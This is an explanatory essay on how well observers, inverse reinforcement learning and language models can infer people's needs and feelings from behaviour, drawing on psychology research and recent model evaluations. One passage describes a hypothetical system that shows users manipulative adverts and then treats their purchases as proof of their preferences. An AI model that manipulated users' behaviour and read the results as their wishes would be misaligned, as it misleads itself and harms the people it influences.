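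The scoring rules come from experiments. Researchers arouse a motive in one group, for example by making people worry about whether others like them, and look for themes that are more common in that group's stories than in a comparison group's. A scoring rule for affiliation would fail if arousing the motive did not change the scores, and it would be in doubt if the scores did not predict any behaviour.

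Psychologists call the motives they score from stories implicit motives and the ones people claim on questionnaires self-attributed motives, and the two are only weakly related. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and estimated the correlation at 0.130 overall and 0.116 for affiliation. For affiliation, this means that differences in one score account for little more than 1% of the differences in the other. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013) found no significant positive correlation between the implicit and self-attributed versions of the same motive in 309 people from the United States and Germany.

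Köllner and Schultheiss, like McClelland, conclude that people have two separate systems of motivation. One works through emotion and determines what a person finds rewarding. The other consists of the person's values, goals and beliefs about themselves. If this is right, Ruth could honestly deny caring about company even though her stories were full of reunions, and neither measure would be faulty.

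A sceptic could reply that the stories are just a bad measure. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and researchers can estimate what it would be without the error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaires)

Reliability ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). Köllner and Schultheiss used average reliabilities of 0.857 for the stories and 0.747 for the questionnaires. With these values, the formula raises the observed correlation from 0.095 to about 0.12, close to the 0.130 they got by correcting the individual results.

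The figure of 0.857 is a generous estimate of the stories' reliability. It mainly reflects whether two scorers agree on the same story, not whether a person would score similarly with other pictures or a month later. It also comes from only about a third of the correlations, because the other studies did not report reliability in a usable form. Köllner and Schultheiss think consistency between pictures is the wrong test for this method, but critics have long considered the lack of such consistency a serious defect.

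Even if the critics are right that the stories' reliability is only 0.3, the corrected correlation is only 0.20. Reliability would have to be about 0.05 to raise the correlation to 0.5, which would make the scores almost entirely noise. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that story scores predict outcomes, and that these differ from the outcomes questionnaires predict. Poor reliability can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

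The measures also differ in content. A story is a response to one imagined situation, while a questionnaire usually covers a person's general habits. One group of researchers found better agreement when they matched the content of the two more closely, but others failed to repeat this. So a low correlation does not prove that there are two systems, but it does show that an observer cannot use the stories to work out what people would say about their own motives, or the other way round.

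Neither measure would settle the dispute between Ruth and her brother. Researchers in this tradition speak of a "need for affiliation", but Köllner and Schultheiss define it as a capacity for getting pleasure from close, friendly relationships. Someone could have a great capacity for this pleasure and manage without it, or have little and still be harmed by isolation. A high score would make it more plausible that Ruth seeks company in general, but it would not show that she was seeking or getting it when she messaged her friends.

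### Offering the need as a guess

The American psychologist Marshall Rosenberg, in *Nonviolent Communication* (2015), teaches a compassionate way of talking to people. Extinction Rebellion's *Nonviolent Communication*, a guide for climate activists, quotes his basic principle: "underlying all human actions are needs that people are seeking to meet". The principle covers harmful acts too. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, explains that in Rosenberg's theory people resort to violence when they do not see a more effective way to meet a need.

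University of New Mexico's *Nonviolent Communication* illustrates the method's four steps with a teacher in an untidy classroom. She says what she observes (papers all over the floor), how she feels (irritated), and what she needs (more order), and then asks the children to pick the papers up. To understand someone else, a listener goes through the same steps for that person, but has to guess the feeling and the need.

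It is hard to think of any behaviour that could refute Rosenberg's principle that some need lies behind every act, because the principle doesn't specify which needs lead to which acts. If Ruth messages her friends, an observer can say she is seeking company. If she stops, the observer can say she is seeking rest, and if she sends them insults, that she is seeking respect. A critic would have to find an act with no need behind it, but whenever the critic rules out one need, the observer can suggest another.

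The principle can still be useful. A mechanic's assumption that every fault has a cause keeps her looking for one, even though no unexplained breakdown could refute it. Similarly, Rosenberg's principle may lead a teacher to wonder what a disruptive child is missing before she blames him. But it cannot support one attribution over another. Ruth's brother could not cite it as evidence that she messages people for company, because it would fit equally well if she did so to meet any other need.

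Functional analysis also starts from the general assumption that some result keeps a behaviour going, and one puzzling case would not refute that either. But the analyst has to name the result and predict what will happen when the behaviour no longer produces it, and that prediction can be wrong, as the one about Leo could have been.

The practice of Nonviolent Communication is more open to correction than its principle. A listener is supposed to offer the need as a guess and let the other person correct it. Instead of telling Ruth that she is meeting her need for company, her brother might ask, "Are you messaging people because you'd like more company?" If she answers that she is arranging their mother's care, that is evidence against his guess, and he would never have got it by watching her.

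This only partly answers the objection. He can stop claiming that Ruth needs company and guess instead that she needs to feel useful, so her answer counts against his specific claim but not against the principle. He also relies on her answer being right. If she says yes, she may only be agreeing with a plausible suggestion, much as Nisbett and Wilson's readers did about the messy crib. Zhou and colleagues' interviewer ran the same risk by asking adolescents, for example, whether they had hit someone on the bus to get his attention.

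### Why autistic people flap their hands

Many autistic people flap their hands, rock or spin, which many of them call stimming. Observers have long seen it as self-stimulation that shuts out the world and interferes with concentration. One prominent review traced its onset to a "self-imposed restricted environment", and some therapies try to eliminate it. Before 2019, hardly any researchers had asked autistic adults why they do it. For *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’*, Kapp, Steward and colleagues (2019) asked 31 autistic adults in England, in interviews and focus groups.

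Most participants said stimming was comfortable or calming. They said the repeated movement helped them control a build-up of noise, racing thoughts or strong emotion, including happiness. Luke, who worked long hours in a care home, rotated his wrist and found his thoughts slowed to the rhythm of his hand. Two participants said they flapped with open hands and outstretched arms when they were happy, but lower and closer to the body when they were distressed. Max often half-closed his eyes during his interview. An interviewer might have taken this for boredom, but he said it helped him concentrate.

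According to these accounts, the adults need relief from overload, and stimming is one way they get it. Their evidence is strongest on whether they feel this need is met. In an earlier online survey of 100 autistic adults, which Kapp and colleagues cite, 80% said they generally or sometimes enjoyed stimming, and 72% said someone had told them not to do it.

The purpose of stimming is harder to determine. Many participants experienced it as involuntary, at least when it began, so they could not always report an intention. If an experiment showed that someone flaps as much in an empty room as in company, that would suggest a sensory function. It would not show whether the movement shuts out the world or calms the person, since either kind of movement could continue when nobody is watching. The adults can add what they feel before and after the movement.

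Their accounts also show a problem with comparing rates. Several participants stimmed freely only when they were alone or with people who accepted it, because others had judged them for it. If an analyst found that such a person flapped more when alone, embarrassment around others might explain part of the difference. Not all stimming is sensory, either. One participant, Sam, sometimes did it to annoy the staff where he lived.

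The adults could be mistaken about whether stimming brings relief. Sally could roughly compare before and after, because she had learned from online videos to wave her hands more. She said this helped her stave off panic attacks, for example in crowded lifts. Rose felt "more on edge" when she suppressed her movements. Max pressed his fingers together when he was anxious, but said it did not help. Observers who say that stimming disrupts concentration are also making a causal claim, and several participants reported the opposite. Researchers could test both claims by giving people the same task with and without freedom to move, and measuring their performance and signs of stress.

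These adults report distress when they cannot get relief, which supports the claim that they need it but does not show that each of them needs to flap or rock. Rose could avoid noise by spending her lunch break in her car, so a quiet place was sometimes another way for her to get relief. But a therapist who stops the movement without providing an alternative may record a success while leaving the need unmet.

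Observers have some evidence that the person lacks. Sinead, for example, did not realise she had been pinching the skin around her husband's nails until he told her he was sore. Participants largely accepted that stims which hurt someone were a problem. However, observers do not always agree on the reasons for a behaviour. In *Sensory Processing Profiles and Observed Behaviour*, a study of children with autism or intellectual disability, caregivers' reports of how a child responded to sensations did not consistently match the sensory functions that practitioners attributed to the child's behaviour. The same caregivers' answers to two questionnaires did not consistently match either.

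An observer can sometimes test an interpretation of behaviour on the spot. *Towards a concept of embodied autonomy* describes an imaginary autistic patient, Seb, who has waited 45 minutes in a noisy room. When a hurried doctor presses him to agree to a treatment, Seb flaps his arm and clicks his tongue. A doctor who thinks Seb is not listening will press harder. If Seb is overloaded, more pressure will make things worse, but a few minutes of quiet should make the flapping subside.

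The adults' accounts also have limits. Kapp and colleagues, two of whom are autistic, looked for evidence of coping when they analysed the interviews, though they looked for other patterns too. None of their participants had a severe intellectual disability or minimal language, whereas functional analysis grew out of work with people who often could not explain themselves. A speaking adult's explanation of her own flapping may therefore not apply to a child who cannot speak, and nor may the results of an experiment on that child apply to her.

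## Why does the same behaviour fit several different needs?

Researchers could ask autistic adults why they flap their hands, and Leo's analyst could change what followed when he hit himself. An observer who can do neither has to infer the explanation from the behaviour. This is hard because people with different needs often do the same thing, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the observer assumes.

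### How much a message can show

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a woman feels supported, and he knows only that her friends sent her supportive messages this week. In this invented example, 700 out of 1,000 people like her feel supported and 300 do not. Friends sent supportive messages to 60% of those who feel supported (420 people) and 50% of those who do not (150 people). Of the 570 people who got messages, 420 feel supported, or about 74%. The observer would have said 70% without knowing about the messages, so he has learned very little from them.

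Now suppose that people who feel unsupported ask for more help, and that 80% of them get supportive messages as a result. That makes 240 unsupported people who get messages instead of 150, and the share of recipients who feel supported falls to 420 out of 660, or about 64%. The same messages are now weak evidence that she feels unsupported.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

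odds after = odds before × (share of supported people who get messages ÷ share of unsupported people who get them)

The odds start at 7 to 3. Multiplying them by 60/50 gives 2.8 to 1, or a 74% probability, and multiplying by 60/80 gives 1.75 to 1, or 64%.

Watching for longer may not help. Imagine two observers who both see supportive messages in ten different weeks and count each week as separate evidence. One believes that the figure for unsupported people is 50%, and the other believes that it is 80%. After ten weeks, the first is 94% sure that the woman feels supported, while the second puts the chance at 12%. They have seen exactly the same messages, and each new one has driven them further apart. (They are also both too confident, because messages from the same friends in successive weeks are not really separate evidence.)

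Finding out which figure is right usually means asking the people who get such messages whether they feel supported. An observer who never asks the woman herself is therefore still relying on what other people have said about themselves, or on a guess. The same is true of a language model that judges people from their messages.

### Inferring goals from actions

Computer scientists study a more ambitious version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A machine then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the observer starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have worked on nearly the same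 problem since the 1980s.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observer knows which situations can arise and what each action leads to, and that the person acts in the best possible way for her goals. The observer must then find the reward functions that would make her behaviour optimal, and even with these advantages there are always many. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, no behaviour is better than any other, so whatever she does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the all-zero reward function, but it is not guaranteed to pick the right one.

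Sensible explanations can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose Ruth walks to a café every Friday, talks to a friend there and goes home. The table gives two invented explanations, with a number for how much each step is worth to her.

| | She likes the conversation | She likes the outing |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | −1 | 5 |
| Talking to the friend | 6 | 0 |
| Leaving without talking | 0 | −6 |
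| **Total if she goes and talks** | **5** | **5** |
| **Total if she goes but doesn't talk** | **−1** | **−1** |
| **Total if she stays at home** | **0** | **0** |

In the right-hand column, Ruth enjoys getting out of the house and doesn't care about the conversation, but would hate to be rude. The totals are the same in both columns, so she would make the same choices in either case. Her brother could watch her every Friday for a year without learning whether she goes for the company.

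The right-hand column comes from the left-hand one by a general recipe, called potential-based shaping. The observer picks any number for each situation, adds it when an action leads into that situation, and subtracts it when the person moves on. Here the number is 6 for being in the café and 0 for being anywhere else. Written out, with β for the weight a person gives to later rewards compared with immediate ones (1 in this example), the recipe is:

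new reward = old reward + β × (expected number for the next situation) − (number for the present situation)

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers the converse, that every reward function producing the same behaviour can be constructed this way, for a standard model in which people choose better options more often but not always. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for a much wider range of situations and actions. It also adds another source of ambiguity, which is that behaviour puts no limit on the value of things that never happen.

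A change of circumstances can separate the two explanations. Suppose the café closes for a month, so that a walk there only brings Ruth home again. The walk is then worth −1 to her if she likes the conversation, so she stays in, and 5 if she likes the outing, so she keeps walking. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by seeing that person in two sufficiently different environments, or by seeing people who share the same rewards but give different weight to the future. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Leo's analyst was following the same principle when she stopped giving him breaks for hitting.

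### A goal and a way of pursuing it

The café test works only if Ruth is good at getting what she wants. If she might walk there out of habit, or because she forgot it was closed, her walk is much weaker evidence of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about someone's goals without knowing how rational they are (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

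"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats behaviour as the result of a goal and a way of pursuing it, called a planner. The planner covers all of a person's foresight, habits, biases and mistakes. If R is the goal, p is the planner and π is what the person would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R, but does not know p. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to work out one of them.

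Take a woman, Nadia, who eats dessert every night. All of these accounts fit:

| What Nadia wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To enjoy dessert | Sensibly |
| To eat less sugar | Sensibly, until she sees the dessert |
| To avoid dessert | By always doing what serves her goal worst |
| Nothing at all | She would eat dessert whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does | By taking the biggest immediate reward |

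Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the goal and produce the observed behaviour anyway. A new environment could solve the café problem, but hiding the dessert or offering Nadia fruit would not help here, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

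Preferring the simplest account does not rule out the ones that seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an account's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits must generate Nadia's behaviour when run, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The account on which Nadia wants nothing adds only a line or two to that description, saying that she behaves this way whatever her goal, so it is among the simplest. So is the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does.

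They conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic account would have to be longer, because it must specify how strongly each temptation and bias affects her. They argue that judgements of rationality contain a lot of detail that behaviour alone doesn't supply, and that people disagree about these judgements, both between and within cultures.

The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both Nadia's goal and her way of pursuing it, in any account of her, leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged. A woman who wants dessert and gets it sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it and always acts against her own interests. The reversed account is only slightly longer than the original, so an observer cannot use simplicity to decide which goal Nadia has. The only exception is if length is measured in a programming language designed to make the right answer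 short, but its designer would already have to know that answer.

The theorem is more than a curiosity, even though nobody seriously believes that Nadia always acts against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject this account because of what they already assume about human beings, not because of anything they have seen her do. They call such beliefs normative assumptions. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share many of these assumptions.

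The assumptions matter more when people don't share them, as with the explanation that Nadia wants less sugar but gives in to temptation. Suppose she asks her husband at breakfast not to buy any more cake, but he buys one and she eats it that evening. One observer thinks her real goal appears in the morning, when she can think clearly. Another thinks that at breakfast she is repeating what magazines tell her, and that by the evening she knows what she likes. Observing more of the same behaviour would not settle which of them is right. Researchers have built models that estimate a person's goals and short-sightedness together, but they had to decide in advance what short-sightedness looks like.

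### Assumptions that give an answer

Observers who want a single answer therefore have to add an assumption to what they see in the behaviour. Economists often assume that they know what one option is worth. A study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. Rawat and Rust show why this works by counting the unknowns. Suppose there are ten situations with three possible actions in each. The observer is looking for 30 rewards, but the behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions must add up to one in every situation. If he knows the reward for one action in each situation, 20 unknowns remain and he can solve for them, provided he also knows what the person expects to happen and how much weight she gives to the future.

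A wrong assumption of this kind fits the behaviour as well as a correct one. Suppose Ruth's choices show that an evening of messaging is worth 3 more to her than an evening of silence. If silence is worth 0, messaging is worth 3, and she enjoys it. If she dreads silence and it is worth −5, messaging is worth −2, so she slightly dislikes it but does it because silence is worse. Her brother would see the same evenings either way, but her claim to be lonely is much less surprising if she dreads silence.

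Observers also have to know what options a person has. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that the reward an observer infers from someone's behaviour can reflect beliefs and constraints that the observer left out. Someone who takes the bus because she can't afford a car will look like someone who likes buses. Similarly, a person with no friends nearby may look like someone who prefers messages to visits.

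Beliefs cause similar trouble, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Calling fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer could tell which goal she had if he knew what she believed about Bob's cards and assumed that she was acting sensibly on that belief.

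Inference from behaviour can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The project only needed to predict which routes people would take on roads much like those they already use, and different reward functions that fit the same trips will mostly make the same predictions there. Their predictions differ when circumstances change, and they imply different reasons for the traveller's choice.

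### Recent results on what behaviour can reveal

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the limits more precise, particularly for people who are biased or still learning. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options that can turn out well or badly. If she mistakes bad results for good ones, or the reverse, at a fixed rate, her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options turn out well at different rates. Suppose half of Ruth's conversations go well, but she remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. Then 70% seem good to her (50% plus 40% of the other 50%), and she will keep choosing them just as someone with an accurate memory would if 70% of their conversations went well. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two she is.

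Confirmation bias is different, because a person who has it discounts bad results more heavily the surer she is. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this by making the chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who is already confident carries on. The proof assumes that she is confident enough at the start, and the same test can fail for a bias that works at a fixed rate. Testing Ruth this way would mean arranging a run of bad conversations for her, which would be cruel, and it is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

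People who are still discovering what they like raise another problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her choices get close to the best possible on average, he can learn which option is best for her by copying her latest choice. But no method can guarantee that he will learn *how much* better it is than the others. For that he needs a stronger assumption, for example that she picks each option more often the more she values it and that her own estimates become accurate over time. So knowing that messaging is the best option Ruth has found does not show that it is good enough for her.

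*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states the general limit on what records of past behaviour can show. Suppose a person would leave the same records in two possible worlds but want different things in each. Any method that uses only the records must answer the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. A longer archive doesn't help if it would also be the same in both. The remedies are to intervene, find good reasons to rule out one of the worlds, or get a reliable statement from the person.

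The observer can ask Nadia, but treating her answer as reliable requires an assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, what she says is one more piece of behaviour, and the observer needs a view about how her words relate to her goals before he can learn anything from them. They note that people's descriptions of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Her answer is still better evidence than a guess, because "people usually know roughly what they want" is a far more plausible assumption than most of those the observer would need if he didn't ask her.

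Questions can also improve the evidence from behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who show a robot how to do a task but overlook some features of it. The robot's designers direct the person's attention to those features and collect new demonstrations, which they treat as better evidence about the neglected features. An observer who still cannot decide between several goals might choose the action whose worst result across those goals is least bad, which avoids attributing any one of them to the person. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) develops this approach.

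### From a preference to a need

Even if an observer solves all these problems and knows for certain that Nadia prefers dessert to no dessert, he still doesn't know whether she needs it. If she has diabetes, she may prefer the dessert but need to avoid it.

A reward function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, and adding the same amount to every number usually changes no choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call this ambiguity unproblematic, which is true for preferences because the order of the outcomes stays the same. But it matters for needs, because the ranking doesn't show the point below which a person comes to harm. Ruth's options could all be above that point or all below it.

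An observer may also have influenced the behaviour it is interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. The purchases fit equally well whether the adverts changed what people want or pushed them into acting against what they want. Any organisation that treats its users' behaviour as proof of what they need has this problem if it also influences that behaviour.

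To infer a need from a preference, an observer has to add a claim about harm and support it with evidence of how people fare, not what they choose. For Nadia, that might mean comparing her health and mood in months with and without dessert. Even if Ruth's brother knew for certain that she would rather message her friends than do anything else available to her, and could predict every message she will send next week, he would still have to find out how she is doing to judge whether she needs to message them.

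## How well do language models infer what people experience?

Ruth's brother has only seen her holding a phone, but a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) could process every message she sends and receives. Researchers test what models can infer from such material by comparing the models' conclusions with people's self-reports. In tests that include human observers, models do about as well as strangers or slightly better, but neither comes close to matching the self-reports. Some of the worst results are for support and belonging, which matter most for a need like Ruth's.

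### Private messages and eight questionnaires

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten language models could predict adolescents' questionnaire answers from their private messages. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated about 2.41 million Instagram direct messages and completed eight questionnaires about their social lives and social media use. All ten models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them on their own computers, so the messages never had to leave the researchers' secure system.

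The questionnaires asked about the past month, so Ding and colleagues gave the models only messages from the 30 days before each participant answered, and left out the content of photos and videos. They compared four ways of supplying these messages, and a targeted search worked best overall. For each question, a model generated phrases that people might use in conversation, such as a remark about still being awake at a certain hour, and the software retrieved messages that resembled them.

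The table gives the results for the targeted search. Closeness is 100% when a prediction matches the participant's score and 0% when it is as far off as the scale allows. Spread is how much the predictions varied between participants relative to how much the participants' own scores varied. A spread of 1 means they varied equally.

| Questionnaire | Correlation | Closeness | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
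| Talking about mental health | 0.38 | 82% | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 0.31 | 87% | 0.95 |
| Bad treatment by peers | 0.27 | 92% | 1.10 |
| Belonging | 0.05 | 76% | 0.50 |
| Disturbed sleep | 0.05 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Comparing oneself with others | -0.14 | 83% | 0.45 |
| Support from friends | -0.22 | 69% | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | -0.23 | 74% | 0.55 |

The models did best on conversations about mental health, discrimination and bad treatment by peers, all of which can happen in the messages themselves. Even at the highest correlation, 0.38, the predictions accounted for only about 14% of the variation between participants. For belonging, the predictions were practically unrelated to the participants' answers.

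Participants whom the models predicted to have more support tended to report slightly less of it. With 79 participants, a correlation of -0.22 is at the edge of what chance could produce, so it is weak evidence that the predictions ran opposite to what participants reported. It is much stronger evidence that the models did not predict support well, and the correlation was negative for all four ways of supplying the messages. This may be because unsupported people ask for more help, as suggested earlier.

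Ding and colleagues attribute the pattern to appraisal, meaning how a person judges an event. Messages can show that a friend offered help, but not whether the participant felt supported by it. This explanation fits belonging well, because that questionnaire asked participants how connected and close to others they felt.

This explanation fits the wording of two other questionnaires less well. The support questions asked how *often* friends or followers had posted or messaged to help, to listen, or to show that the participant could count on them. Answering them is closer to counting events than to reporting a feeling. The discrimination questions asked whether participants had *felt* discriminated against, yet the models did comparatively well on them. Perhaps a slur is a fairly reliable sign that its target felt discriminated against, while people differ more in what they count as help.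 Some of the support may also have come through public posts or other platforms, which weren't included in the models' input.

### Close on average, wrong about individuals

The predictions about self-comparison had a closeness of 83%, although their correlation with the participants' answers was slightly negative. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Closeness for one person is:

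closeness = 1 − (size of the error ÷ largest possible error)

Suppose four people answer a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and two models predict their scores. The first predicts 3 for everybody. The second predicts a slightly different score for each person, but ranks the four in reverse order.

| | Own score | Same prediction for all | Reversed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
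| Ben | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Carl | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Dora | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| **Average closeness** | | **81%** | **78%** |

The reversed predictions have a correlation of -1 with the true scores, the worst possible, but still average 78% closeness because they stay near the middle of the scale, where no error can be very large. Similarly, Ding and colleagues' models made predictions about self-comparison and belonging that varied only about half as much as the participants' own scores.

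A model that has learned roughly how teenagers answer such questions can therefore come close to most of their answers without knowing anything about a particular teenager. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it doesn't help a school identify the pupils who feel least supported so that it can offer them help. When Ding and colleagues divided the support scale into four equal bands, the predictions fell in the right band 26% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a band at random.

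### Two opposite errors about support

The support scale runs from 0, for someone who received no supportive messages in the past month, to 4. For one participant, a model found that friends had replied supportively, listened and offered practical help. It treated these messages as direct evidence of support that called for a high score. It predicted 3.8, but the participant's own score was 0.

For another participant, a model also identified several supportive exchanges but discounted many of them because the participant was giving support, the friend was asking for it, or the exchange seemed casual. It predicted 0, but the participant's score was 3.2. If the models had only overestimated support, researchers could have corrected the error by lowering every prediction. That would not have improved this prediction, which was already too low, or corrected the order in which the models ranked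 participants.

Both cases come from a set of 204 reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. Ding and colleagues chose half from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. Software replaced the private messages quoted in the traces with short descriptions, and the researchers then classified every sentence by its function, such as locating evidence, interpreting it or assigning a score.

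On the topics that models predicted best, a common mistake was confusing whose experience a message described. One model combined several references to suicidal thoughts with the participant's replies to friends who were struggling, and predicted a score of 3.5 out of 4 for talking about mental health, when the participant had scored 0. In more accurate traces, models separated the participant's experiences from other people's, for example by excluding an insult aimed at somebody else.

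On the other topics, models often found relevant messages but drew stronger conclusions than the messages supported. One model predicted the maximum belonging score of 7 based on affectionate emojis and frequent two-way conversation, but the participant had scored 2. Models also treated a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. One found nothing that linked a participant's tiredness or anxiety to social media and predicted 0 for problematic use, but the participant had scored 3.33 out of 4. The instructions had allowed the models to give no answer if the evidence was insufficient.

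The evidence for this diagnosis comes from reading individual traces closely. The sentence counts add little support, since sentences that inferred an inner feeling beyond the evidence made up 0.76% of the sentences in traces with large errors and 0.69% in those with small errors. A trace may also omit whatever determined the prediction, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

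### Writers, readers and models

A model's score is more informative when compared with a human score. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit posts they had written and mark every emotion each post expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each of the 729 posts using the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

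Li and colleagues scored the labels on precision, the share of the emotions named that the writer had also marked, and recall, the share of the writer's emotions that were named. The F1 score, which combines the two and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for readers similar to the writer and 0.28 for dissimilar readers. The models scored higher because they found more of the writers' emotions, with recall of 0.50, against 0.29 for similar readers and 0.24 for dissimilar ones. Precision was almost the same for all three groups, at 0.36 to 0.38. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made hardly any difference.

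Agreement was highest when the writer had stated the emotion explicitly, for instance by using the word "happy". It was poor for posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. These scores probably overstate how well readers and models infer what people feel, because the writers labelled what their posts expressed, and people do not always post what they feel.

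*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) compares what people felt with what they expressed in 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. For each post, the person who posted it described the event behind it, what they had felt at the time, and what emotion the post expressed. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of posts. Readers and models both did much worse on these posts, even though they only had to identify the expressed emotion.

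On a test set of 1,440 posts, individual readers had an F1 score of about 0.47 when identifying which of six emotions the author felt, where random guessing would give about 0.17. A majority vote of three readers reached 0.48, and a model trained on the other posts reached 0.51. Voting helped so little because readers tended to make the same mistakes, and they agreed with one another (0.57) more than with the author. So if several observers all think Ruth sounds content, their agreement is not much better evidence than one observer's judgement.

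The people who wrote the posts had also rated their appraisals of the event, such as how pleasant it was and how much control they had over it. On average, readers guessed these ratings no better than if they had given every post the average rating. The trained model did better than the readers on every appraisal except pleasantness, where the two were about equal.

### Speech, frontier models and inferred needs

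El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested speech and language models on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement with a score that works like a correlation but also falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The models' agreement with the speakers was close to zero on how calm or excited the speakers felt and about 0.3 on how positive or negative they felt. Human observers did no better, scoring -0.18 and 0.35 respectively.

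The results were much better for passages that a language model rated as personally significant to the speaker. In the most significant group, agreement for the model's predictions of positive or negative feeling reached 0.8, but it fell almost to zero for passages of low significance. People may reveal more when they talk about things that matter to them. However, the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings, and only for obvious errors. If the finding holds, a long message from Ruth about a friendship would be better evidence of how she feels than a month of messages arranging lunch.

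The models in these tests were not the most capable available. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave people's essays and posts to three stronger models (Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Sol). They compared the models' scores with the writers' self-reports of anger, anxiety, depression, empathy and five personality traits. The average correlations were between 0.32 and 0.35. Chiron, a model they trained specifically to estimate psychological characteristics, reached 0.39.

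The frontier models' scores also stayed too close to the middle. On the five personality traits, they varied only about 40% as much as the self-reports, compared with 57% for Chiron's scores.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory, along with 23 other characteristics. For each of 5,001 Reddit posts, GPT-4o answered questionnaires as if it had written the post. It worked from a summary produced either by software that counts emotional and social words or by a language model that picks out psychological patterns.

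To validate the scores, Harry and colleagues compared the two methods and checked whether scores differed between online communities as psychological theory would predict. They did not check the scores against the writers' own answers. The two methods' scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06, so knowing that one method rated somebody high on relatedness, for example, would barely help predict the other method's rating.

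Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, meaning that the two methods use the scales differently. But a correlation does not change if one method's scores are all higher or more spread out, so simple calibration differences cannot explain it. They also report that the two methods give similar overall profiles, with an average correlation of 0.71 across the 26 characteristics of a post. That could happen merely because both methods score nearly everybody high on some characteristics and low on others. At least one method must be a poor measure of relatedness, and perhaps both are.

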